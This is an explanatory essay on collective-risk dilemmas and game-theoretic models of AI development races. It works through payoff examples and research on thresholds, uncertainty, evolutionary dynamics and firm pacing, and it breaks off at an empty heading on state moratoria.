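# Failing together: collective-risk dilemmas and the conditions for coordinated restraint on AI

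## What it means to fail together

A collective-risk dilemma is a game in which every player risks losing what it has kept for itself unless the group's combined effort reaches a target. In this sense, a game is any situation in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose, including treaties and commercial rivalry. Governments face something like this dilemma over climate change, since each gains from its own emissions but all suffer from the total. Companies and states that develop advanced AI may face it too. Each gains by moving fast, but if too many do so, they could all lose more in a disaster than any of them had gained.

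An old joke about the American Revolution has the same structure. As the delegates to the Continental Congress prepared to sign the Declaration of Independence, John Hancock supposedly told them that they must all hang together, and Benjamin Franklin replied that they must indeed, "or most assuredly we shall all hang separately." The evidence that Franklin said this is weak. Bell (2019), in *The Declaration of Independence*, traced the story to a biographical sketch that Jared Sparks published in 1840 without citing a source. Older sources credit Richard Penn, a former lieutenant governor of Pennsylvania who left for Britain in the summer of 1775. Alexander Graydon's memoirs named him in 1811, and the future president Adams, in *John Adams to Richard Cranch, 15 April 1786*, had already called the line "Dick Penns bon Mot", though he puzzlingly dated it to 1784. The earliest known record,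 reprinted in Bell (2025), *It is a true saying of a Wit*, is a letter of 14 April 1776 in which the Virginia delegate Carter Braxton credited only "a Wit". Penn is the most likely author, and if Franklin did use the line, he was probably repeating it.

Braxton's letter is more instructive than the joke. He argued for delaying independence, and wrote that he would favour it once he saw "a Coalition formed sufficient to withstand the Power of Britain". He would take the risk only if enough others did. In the joke, read literally, nobody has a reason to desert, because deserters hang too. In real dangers, a deserter may often come out ahead, at least for a while, and whether that happens matters a great deal.

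### The vocabulary

A player is anyone whose choice affects the result, here a company or a state. A payoff is a number for how much a player values a result, counting everything the player cares about. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Players can therefore remain in an equilibrium that all of them dislike.

A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide it, such as street lighting or clean air. People can provide one by giving something up or by holding back, as when they limit pollution. They would provide safety from a shared AI disaster by holding back. Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's eighteenth-century example of draining a meadow. Hume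 argued that two neighbours can agree to do it because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

A threshold is the level of combined effort, or of danger, at which the outcome switches between safety and disaster. Thresholds change the incentive to free ride. If a proposal needs thirteen votes, the thirteenth passes it and a fourteenth adds nothing, so a voter's reason to turn out depends on how close to thirteen she expects the count to be. Games with many players and a target build on this feature, but two players are enough to show how a shared danger changes incentives.

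### Two developers and a pause

Suppose two AI developers each choose between pausing and racing, which means developing AI capability as fast as they can. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. If both pause, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

Each player gets 1 more by racing than by pausing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1, when both could have had 3 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to race.

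Now suppose that if one or both developers race, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that lowers each developer's payoff by L. If each developer judges results by its average payoff, this risk subtracts 0.2L from every payoff except the 3 for joint pausing. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 0.2L, pausing alone −0.2L, and joint racing 1 − 0.2L.

With L = 2, the deduction is 0.4. If the other developer pauses, racing yields 3.6 and pausing yields 3. If the other developer races, racing yields 0.6 and pausing yields −0.4. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, so a danger that both developers acknowledge may not stop them from racing.

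With L = 10 the deduction is 2, so racing against a developer that pauses now yields only 2, less than the 3 from joint pausing. Each developer would therefore rather pause if the other does. If the other races, racing yields −1 and pausing −2, so each would rather race. A game with this structure is called an assurance game, or stag hunt. It has two equilibria, joint pausing and joint racing, and both developers prefer joint pausing. The game takes this form once L exceeds 5, because the payoff from racing against a developer that pauses, 4 − 0.2L, then falls below 3.

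Finally, suppose joint racing is more dangerous than racing alone. The chance of disaster is still 20% with one racer but 50% with two, and L is 4. Joint racing is now worth 1 − 2 = −1, racing alone 3.2, and pausing alone −0.8. Each developer does better to pause if the other races and to race if the other pauses. This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. In both of its stable outcomes, one developer races and the other pauses.

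| Case | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% chance, L = 2 | 3 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% chance, L = 10 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | Assurance game |
| 20% with one racer, 50% with two, L = 4 | 3 | 3.2 | −0.8 | −1 | Chicken |

In the assurance game, a greater danger does not guarantee that developers will stop. If a rival is already racing, racing beats pausing by 1 at every value of L, because one racer is enough to bring on the whole danger and a second adds none. A larger L instead lowers the confidence in the rival that a developer needs before it pauses. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is the better bet when p is greater than 5/L. The developer must therefore be more than 83% sure at L = 6, more than 50% sure at L = 10, and more than 10% sure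 at L = 50. A developer that looked only at the worst case would race at any L, because the worst outcome of racing is always 1 better than the worst outcome of pausing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) treats that sort of caution as better suited to contests in which an opponent wants one to do badly, which a rival developer in an assurance game does not.

The odds of disaster matter as much as the stakes. If the chance of disaster from joint racing stays at 50% and L rises to 10, pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 3 rather than 2 if the rival pauses, and −2 rather than −4 if the rival races, so no agreement would be necessary. Much therefore depends on the technical question of whether a second racer makes disaster much more likely or hardly changes the odds.

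L also includes only the losses that a developer would bear itself or cares about. Harm to others affects its payoffs only if the law makes it answer for that harm or it cares about the people harmed. A disaster could therefore be ruinous for the public and still leave two developers in a prisoner's dilemma.

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to pace development, and that the signatories thought no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. The article called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma". It may be one, but the reported facts fit an assurance game equally well. In both games, developers do better if they all stop than if they all race, and a developer that stops alone does worst. The games differ in what a developer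 would do if it were sure that its rivals had stopped, which a petition cannot show.

Which game the developers are in matters in practice because it affects how a rival responds to a public first move. If one developer visibly pauses in the assurance game (L = 10), the rival gets 3 for pausing and 2 for racing, so it pauses too. At L = 2 the rival races for 3.6, and in chicken it races for 3.2. A developer in chicken that foresees this will commit to racing first and leave the other to yield. Unilateral restraint, which means slowing or stopping without any assurance that rivals will do the same, can start a joint pause in the assurance game, but in the other two games it lets the rival gain by racing.

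### Four ways of failing

Groups can fail to restrain themselves because members are tempted to free ride, because they fear that others will not cooperate, because they cannot agree on who does what, or because they disagree about whether the danger is real. Several of these causes can operate at once, and fixing one may leave the others unchanged.

The obvious remedy for temptation is to change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma with L = 2, a developer gains 0.6 by racing while its rival pauses. If cheating is always punished, a penalty larger than 0.6 removes that gain; if inspectors catch only half of all cheating, the penalty has to exceed 1.2. But even when punishment is certain, a penalty between 0.6 and 1 leaves racing as the better reply to a rival that races. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and the developers still need some reason to trust each other. Pausing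 becomes the better choice whatever the rival does only when the certain penalty exceeds 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding also points out that money spent on monitoring and punishment makes the good more expensive than it would be with willing cooperation.

Fear can lead two developers to race even when neither wants to cheat the other. In the assurance game, each may race because it expects the other to. Verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement, can give them some grounds for confidence. So can a minimum participation clause, a rule that an agreement binds nobody until enough parties have joined. If a promise to pause takes effect only once both developers have made it, a developer that signs and complies can do no worse than the −1 of joint racing, provided that the other keeps its word, and at L = 10 keeping it is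 in the other's interest. People also dislike being the "sucker" on whose effort others free-ride, and the same encyclopedia entry cites evidence that this dislike can hold back contributions whether or not contributing is in their interest. A group may therefore need more reassurance than the payoffs alone would suggest.

Parties that trust each other and want a deal can still fail to get one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* illustrates this with two friends who want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If each insists, they both go alone. Two developers might be in the same position over the terms of a pause, with the leader favouring a freeze at present capabilities and the other favouring a ceiling high enough to let it catch up. Once the friends agree on a concert, nobody has to police them, because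 either would be worse off leaving. They need a way to choose, such as a mediator or compensation for whoever gives way. If the same choice recurs, each also has a reason to hold out now for better terms later.

Chicken is a harsher version of the dispute over who gives way. If each developer in the example tosses a coin to decide, which is an equilibrium with these payoffs, both race a quarter of the time. An agreement to pause together would also need some enforcement, since either developer could gain 0.2 by breaking it.

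Disagreement about the danger can prevent a pause even when only one developer doubts it. Suppose both developers put the cost of disaster at 10, but one thinks its chance is 20% and the other 4%. The doubter's expected loss is 0.4, the same as when L = 2, so it races whatever its rival does. The worried developer wants to pause only if its rival does too. Knowing that its rival will race, it also races, and by its own estimate gets −1 instead of the 3 it would get from a joint pause. The example also assumes that a joint pause is worth 3 even if there is no danger. A developer that saw a pause as mere delay would value it less, and might refuse even a perfectly enforced agreement. Penalties and inspectors do not answer that objection, but shared tests and jointly examined evidence might. These might also fail, because when evidence is thin, reasonable parties can start from different beliefs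 and keep disagreeing for a long time.

Which of these failures threatens AI development is partly a question of fact, and different kinds of evidence help answer it in different ways. Models, like the two-developer example, show which assumptions lead to a conclusion, but they cannot supply the true value of L. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and observes how people respond, which often differs from the equilibrium prediction. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in 1950, the pair did not settle into constant defection. But no experimenter can put a participant's survival at stake. Treaties and arms races involved real governments and real ruin, but history offers few cases, and no one can rerun them with a single condition changed. The conduct of AI companies is the most direct evidence,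 and what a developer does while a rival is visibly holding back is more informative than anything it signs. This evidence is also the hardest to interpret, because a company's public statements may be strategic.

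## When a shared danger makes restraint rational

When only two developers can cause a disaster, each knows that its own choice matters. In a larger group, a party that shows restraint may achieve nothing because too few others do the same. Economists and biologists study this problem with a formal game called the collective-risk dilemma. Each of N players starts with an endowment e and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. If the pool reaches a target T, everyone keeps the rest of their endowment. If it falls short, there is a probability p that everyone loses the rest. Contributions are not returned in either case. (From here on, p is this probability of loss, not the probability that a rival pauses.) For an AI developer, the endowment would be what it could gain by racing, and its contribution would be the part of that gain it gives up by slowing down.

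### Two kinds of equilibrium

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) worked out the equilibria for six players with 40 units each and a target of 120. Their proof has three cases and assumes that p is less than 1.

If the pool ends below 120, anyone who contributed would have done better to give nothing, since the group would have missed the target anyway. The only equilibrium that misses the target is therefore the one in which nobody gives anything. It exists at every p below 1, because a player with 40 units cannot reach 120 alone.

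If the pool ends above 120, somebody could have given slightly less without endangering the target, so this is never an equilibrium.

That leaves a pool of exactly 120, so the group misses the target if any player gives less. A player who gives less does best to give nothing, which leaves 40(1 − p) on average. A player who contributes x to meet the target keeps 40 − x, which is at least as good if 40 − x ≥ 40(1 − p), or x ≤ 40p. Six players will therefore give at most 240p, which reaches 120 only if p is at least one half. For any group of players with equal endowments, the condition is p ≥ T/(Ne), where T is the target, N is the number of players and e is each player's endowment.

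At p = 0.9, a player who gives an equal share of 20 keeps 20, while one who withdraws can expect only 4. Very unequal splits are also stable. For example, three players could give 36 each and the other three 4 each, and nobody would gain by changing. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) makes the same point about unfair splits in general. At p = 0.5, the most anyone will give is 20, so only the equal split is stable.

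When p is below one half, the players do better on average by doing nothing than by meeting the target. At p = 0.4, doing nothing is worth an average of 24 each and meeting the target is worth 20. So whenever the players in this game would all gain from meeting the target, they can sustain it. Their difficulty at high risk is reaching the good equilibrium when the bad one is also available. This result leaves out harm to bystanders, which could lead the public to want the target met at a risk well below one half.

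Reaching the good equilibrium takes trust. Suppose that each player gives either 20 or nothing, so that the group succeeds only if all six give. Giving is then the better bet when the probability that all five others will give exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is 67% at p = 0.6 and 11% at p = 0.9. If the five decide independently, even the 11% threshold requires each of them to be about 64% likely to give. In a group of twelve with a target of 240, the same threshold requires each of the eleven others to be about 82% likely to give.

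### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

Self-interested players in this game stop at exactly 120 and leave no safety margin. This is harmless if everyone knows the target is 120. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) asked what happens if players don't know the target.

In their model, N countries can cut emissions, and a catastrophe costs each country X if total cuts fall short of a threshold. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between Qmin and Qmax. Cheap cuts alone cannot reach even Qmin, so to have any chance of avoiding the catastrophe, countries must also make expensive cuts, which cost cB per unit. Each unit cut by any country also gives every country a small benefit b by slowing gradual warming, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

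Suppose that total cuts already lie between Qmin and Qmax, and a country considers paying for one more unit. That unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/(Qmax − Qmin), which is worth X/(Qmax − Qmin) to the country. It also brings the benefit b. The unit is worth its cost only if these two gains add up to at least cB, which gives the condition

X ≥ (cB − b)(Qmax − Qmin).

The condition either holds for every unit in the range or fails for every unit. If it holds, each country will do its share of reaching Qmax, provided that the others do theirs. If it fails, each country wants to cut less at any total in the range, so cuts shrink until no country makes any. Doing nothing is an equilibrium in both cases, but it is the only one when the condition fails.

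Barrett and Dannenberg used ten players with X = 15, cB = 1 and b = 0.05. With these values, the widest range that still supports restraint is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 units.

| Threshold lies between | Fall in risk from one more unit | Value to the player who pays 1 for it | Value to all ten players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 and 155 | 10 points | 1.55 | 15.50 |
| 140 and 160 | 5 points | 0.80 | 8.00 |
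| 100 and 200 | 1 point | 0.20 | 2.00 |

The group gains from the extra unit in every row, but an individual player gains only in the first. The other two rows are prisoner's dilemmas, even though the loss is equally bad and the average threshold is 150 in all three. Student groups in the laboratory behaved much as the condition predicts.

A known threshold deters players from withdrawing because the group avoids the loss only if every player contributes their share. If the threshold is 150 and each player gives 15 units, a player who withdraws saves 6, gives up 0.75 in gradual benefits and loses 15 for certain. If the threshold could instead lie anywhere within a range, each unit withheld adds only a little to the danger. Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If the loss X is equally likely to be 5 or 25, its average is still 15, and the dividing line stays at 15.8.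 This assumes that players judge by averages, and players who dislike risk would, if anything, have more reason to contribute.

Better science therefore helps only if it narrows the range enough to cross the dividing line. Narrowing the range from 100 units to 20 changes nobody's decision in this model, while narrowing it from 20 to 15 makes restraint an equilibrium. At a range of 20, restraint also becomes an equilibrium if the loss rises to 19 or the cost of a unit falls to 0.80. Where the danger itself is not a strong enough deterrent, even with better science, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that countries impose penalties on each other, such as trade restrictions.

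The companion paper *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) points out that a catastrophe with an uncertain threshold creates the same incentive to free ride as a gradual harm with no threshold, but players have more to lose by free riding.

Developers of advanced AI probably know less about where the threshold for disaster lies than climate negotiators do. Climate scientists can at least give a range of carbon dioxide concentrations, whereas AI developers have no agreed unit for measuring their distance from disaster. But the case for restraint depends on the size of the loss relative to the width of the range in which the threshold might lie, so a loss a hundred times larger supports restraint over a range a hundred times wider. Developers who took extinction to be a real possibility, and counted it in full, could have reason to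 hold back even if they knew very little about the threshold.

### When players copy success

So far the players have calculated their best replies. In *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, Santos and Pacheco (2011) assumed instead that players tend to copy whoever is doing better. They divided a large population at random into groups of N. Cooperators give up a fraction c of their endowment and defectors give nothing. If a group has fewer than M cooperators, then with probability r, which corresponds to p, all its members lose what they have left. The share of cooperators in the population, x, changes at the rate x(1 − x)(fC − fD), where fC and fD are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors.

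Cooperating can be rational even in a single round. If a group has exactly the M cooperators it needs, one who withdraws saves its contribution c but exposes its whole endowment to the risk r, and so does worse on average whenever r is greater than c. Santos and Pacheco write that rational players would all defect, because a defector always earns more than a cooperator in the same group, but that defector may still earn less than it would have by cooperating.

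The same reasoning explains how cooperation can spread by copying. A contribution is decisive only when exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 members contribute. Averaged over all groups, cooperators therefore earn more than defectors when the chance of being decisive exceeds c/r, the ratio of cost to risk. In groups of six that need three cooperators, that chance is 10x²(1 − x)³, where x is the cooperators' share of the population, and it never rises above 0.35. With c = 0.1, cooperators die out from any starting share if r is below about 29%. At r = 50%, they die out if they start below 20% of the population and otherwise settle at about 63%. At r = 100%, the minimum starting share falls to 12% and the final share rises to 74%. Greater danger makes cooperation easier to start and more common once established, but cooperators still need a minimum starting share.

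In a larger group, any one member is less likely to be decisive. If half of each group must cooperate and c is still 0.1, the formula implies that cooperation can survive only when the risk is above about 23% in groups of four, 42% in groups of twelve and 86% in groups of 48. In simulations of a game with several rounds, Hilbe and colleagues also found that groups of twelve typically failed at a risk level where pairs almost always succeeded. Santos and Pacheco concluded that several small agreements might protect the climate better than one world summit. In their simulations of a population of 50, occasional copying mistakes also helped, because they carried the population over the barrier by chance. At high risk, cooperators prevailed most of the time, however few there were at the start.

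LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, applied this kind of model to ethics guidelines for AI research. They likewise found that cooperation did best when groups were small, cooperating required little sacrifice, and the perceived risk of failure was high. Their players are individual researchers, and each group is something like a laboratory or a university department that can sustain its own norms. They assume that anyone who promises to cooperate does so.

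The advice to start with small agreements assumes that each group faces its own threshold, so that a group that meets its target is safe whatever happens elsewhere. That may be true of research norms or a regional fishery, but it isn't true of a disaster that any developer could inflict on everyone. Even with few developers at the frontier, three companies that agreed to slow down would get no protection from a fourth that didn't. The models also let players imitate strategies that do well on average over many games. This is a doubtful guide to how players behave when the loss is final, because nobody can learn from repeated extinctions.

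In a model by Hilbe and colleagues, groups were more likely to succeed when they could contribute over several rounds, especially at intermediate levels of risk. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that with small successive contributions "each can try the other's good faith for a small price." An AI pause carried out in stages might work the same way. But players also exploit the extra rounds. In the simulations in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012), players who gave a steady fair share quickly lost out to players who gave nothing early and made up for it later. At high risk, the winning strategy was to contribute one's full share as late as possible, which leaves a group little time to react if somebody fails to contribute.

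### When the risk itself is uncertain

Players may also be unsure how likely the disaster is. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) varies the risk at random between 0 and 100% from one game to the next. In its model, some players always cooperate, some always defect, and others pay to find out the current risk and cooperate only if it exceeds the level they will tolerate.

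These observers increased cooperation when observation cost little and they tolerated little risk. When they tolerated risks of 60% or 80%, cooperation was lower than in a population without observers. In those cases, raising the cost of observation increased cooperation by driving these observers out. Tests that reveal how dangerous an AI system is may therefore reduce restraint if the people who see the results tolerate high risks. Zhou and colleagues also assume that observers learn the true risk without error, but no existing test of an AI system can measure risk that reliably.

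An earlier model, in Hua, Hui and Liu's *Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions* (2023), includes defectors who pay to watch the first few rounds and start cooperating if the group is falling short and the risk exceeds their tolerance. Hua and colleagues report that cooperation can survive at a risk of 25%, which is too low to sustain it in Santos and Pacheco's example. But conditional cooperation doesn't explain this result, because the observers in that case tolerate any risk up to 50% and so never start cooperating. The fee they paid lets cooperators compete with them. Observers can switch to cooperating only when the risk exceeds their tolerance, and in those cases Hua and colleagues found that switching too late could let free riding take over.

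Restraint may also change the risk over time. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* criticizes models for holding perceived risk fixed while policies change. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) lets cooperation, risk and the cost of cooperating affect one another. In its model, stable cooperation is possible even at low risk if it costs very little, but a state in which everyone free-rides, with risk and cost at their highest, is always possible too. Whether a population escapes that state depends partly on how many cooperate at the start.

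### How much depends on the assumptions

Restraint can be rational without a sharp threshold. In *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026), each additional defector multiplies the group's chance of avoiding disaster by the same factor. If that factor is 0.8, the first defector adds 20 percentage points of risk and the fifth adds about 8. Suppose a player gains 1 by defecting and loses 10 in a disaster. Defecting alone then adds an expected loss of 2, more than the gain, while joining four other defectors adds about 0.8, less than the gain. Both universal restraint and universal defection are therefore equilibria, although the danger rises smoothly. Restraint requires that one player's defection add enough danger to outweigh that player's gain, and a sharp, known threshold is one way to meet this condition.

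Simulations with gentler risk curves give mixed support. Abou Chakra and Traulsen found that replacing the sharp threshold with a smooth curve did not change their main result, and late contributors were still favoured at high risk. Uncertainty about the target was more harmful, cutting the success rate from 95% to 80% in one case and to 50% when the uncertainty was greater. *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas* (2012) compared sharp thresholds with risks that hardly respond to what the group does. A closer link between effort and risk generally favoured cooperation, but only if the target was moderate.

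Inequality between players need not rule out the good equilibrium. If endowments differ, each player will contribute as much as p times its own, so the group can still raise p times its total wealth. But the players can divide the burden in more ways, which gives them more to argue over. Hua and colleagues cite simulations in which poor players contributed only after rich ones had contributed early.

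The players also do not all have to agree on the danger. Suppose one of the six players, each with 40 units, puts p at 0.1 and the rest put it at 0.9. The doubter will give at most 4, but the other five can cover the remaining 116 with about 23 each, well below the 36 each would be willing to give. A single doubter was enough to prevent a pause in the two-developer example, but here the others can make up the shortfall because contributions to a pool are interchangeable. If one racing developer can cause the disaster by itself, the others cannot make up for it by slowing down further.

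For AI, the most fragile assumption is that players care only about how much they keep, not about who is ahead. Huynh and colleagues prove that, whenever p is below 1, the player who gives less in a group has the higher expected payoff, whether or not the group succeeds. This matters only if players want to beat each other. Suppose each unit of lead over the others' average is worth k units of a player's own wealth. In the six-player game with equal shares, a player who withdraws then expects (1 − p)(40 + 20k), against 20 for staying in, so restraint is an equilibrium only if p is at least (1 + k)/(2 + k). The required risk of ruin rises from 50% when leads are worth nothing to 67% when k = 1 and 90% when k = 8. A player that cared only about its lead would withdraw at any risk below 100%.

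## Models of competition to build advanced AI

Players in the collective-risk game want to keep their money, and most of the models discussed so far do not account for who ends up ahead. AI developers may also want to finish first, so models of technology races add a prize for the winner and make the danger depend on what competitors do to win it.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that much of the later work modifies. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins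 safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins. The team wins one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), which leaves a disaster risk of 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Risk therefore rises with enmity and the number of teams, and falls as capability matters more relative to corner-cutting.

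Teams behave differently once they know more. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is low, so a reckless winner emerges only when every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind, however strong both are. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
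|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength, and in the first row each addition to what they know makes it more likely. But when enmity is lower, as in the third row, telling teams about their rivals can also reduce the danger. A developer can hardly avoid learning something about its own strength, so the practical choice is usually between the last two columns.

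In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its model has two states and a parameter m, called decisiveness, that controls how much a lead improves the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50. When m is low, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so states take few risks. Whether openness helps also depends on m. With enmity at 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information when m was above 6, and safer when it was below. Public information leads states that are far apart to take fewer risks and close rivals to take more, and the second effect is larger only when small leads are decisive.

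Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built rapidly in response. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed that the space race was close, which sped it up. Both effects are therefore plausible, but one case for each combination of gap and secrecy is too few to tell which is more common.

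In a case more directly relevant to AI, the loser's precautions also affect the outcome, because both sides run dangerous tests along the way. Each side then invests less in safety, since its caution slows only itself while its rival shares the benefit. When winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, enmity is at its maximum and neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, the formula gives half as much safety as when only the winner's precautions matter.

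### What makes cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to companies without building a formal model. They list five conditions that make companies more likely to jointly maintain their safety spending. Four correspond to the payoffs in the two-developer example: a large gain from joint cooperation, a small extra gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, a small loss from being exploited, and a large loss if everyone defects. The fifth is trust, which corresponds to the probability that the rival will cooperate. Trust can determine whether companies cooperate in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma only a change in the payoffs helps.

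Askell and colleagues also argue that drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. AI companies bear less of it, and a court can't collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. But Askell and colleagues caution against assuming that AI development is a race. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some industries this is worth more than being first. AI development may also have no endpoint, in which case companies compete for a lead they can later lose.

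### Two firms that watch each other

In the formal models above, each competitor chooses once, but real developers can speed up or slow down in response to their rivals. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the rate at which disasters occur, called the hazard, may rise with the firm's distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

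Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βA′), which rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

In an example with r = 0.10, α − β = 0.04, g = 0.5 and time in years, both firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both move at speed g, they stay on the threshold and their profits grow at 0.02 a year without risk. Each firm is then worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5 times its current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow at 0.04 a year, but a constant hazard λ works like extra discounting, so each firm is worth 1/(0.06 + λ) times its current yearly profit. This multiple is 14.3 at a hazard of 0.01, 12.5 at 0.02 and 9.1 at 0.05. Both firms therefore prefer joint pacing to joint racing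 once the hazard exceeds 0.02, which is about a 2% chance of disaster a year.

Whether a strategy is an equilibrium is a separate question from which outcome the firms prefer. Fudenberg and Koh look mainly at Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm responds only to the current positions and has no better strategy from any position. They compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, a leader may slow down to let it, and firms level on the threshold move forward with the threshold. With a constant hazard, two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions.

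The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.02 in the example. Below it, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of this kind has the firms pace forever if they start level on the threshold. A firm that races does at least as well as it would if both raced, because its rival can go no faster. So if joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, either firm will break away, which is why the lower cutoff coincides with the comparison above.

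The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, depends on α itself, which the example hasn't yet specified. If α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, the cutoff is 0.05. Between 0.02 and 0.05, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 0.05, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing no longer is, because a firm in the lead would slow down even if its rival never did.

The cutoffs differ because of how the rival responds. When a leader slows from full speed to g, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If the rival slows too, the leader gets back (1 − g)β, because the rival's slower progress reduces its profits less. A leader therefore needs a larger danger to justify slowing alone than slowing together. The middle region has width (1 − g)β. If α were 0.30 and β 0.26, so that profits depended much more on who was ahead, it would stretch from 0.02 to 0.15.

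Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If they are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and they risk disaster while they wait. At a hazard of 0.04, firms that are level will accept a pause of up to about four and a half years. If safety needs longer than that to catch up, they race even under the pacing strategy. Starting late can therefore make pacing impossible, even for firms that would have kept to it from the beginning.

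Secrecy makes restraint harder. In an extension of the model, firms deploy new capability after a lag of L, and until then it brings no profit or risk and rivals can't see it. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone can respond, and the lead lasts because its rival can't exceed full speed. At a hazard of 0.03, with α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, the firms can sustain pacing if the lag is no longer than about 4.8 years. With α = 0.30 and β = 0.26, the limit is about 11 months. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and survives any lag if the hazard is at or above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, outside evaluators who report on internal models could make pacing sustainable by shortening the lag.

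According to these results, firms that care only about profit can rationally slow down together, but the danger may have to be large before they do. If racing together raised profits at 0.40 a year instead of 0.04, and the firms discounted the future at a rate above 0.40, the lower cutoff at g = 0.5 would be 0.20, and firms would race despite an 18% chance of disaster within a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

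They also take the speed of safety progress as given. Some supporters of racing dispute this. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes their view, presents their argument that researchers need the most capable systems both as objects of study and as assistants, so slowing AI down would also slow safety research. If that is right, g falls when the firms slow down, and pacing on the threshold takes longer and is worth less than the model implies.

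### When states might choose a moratorium

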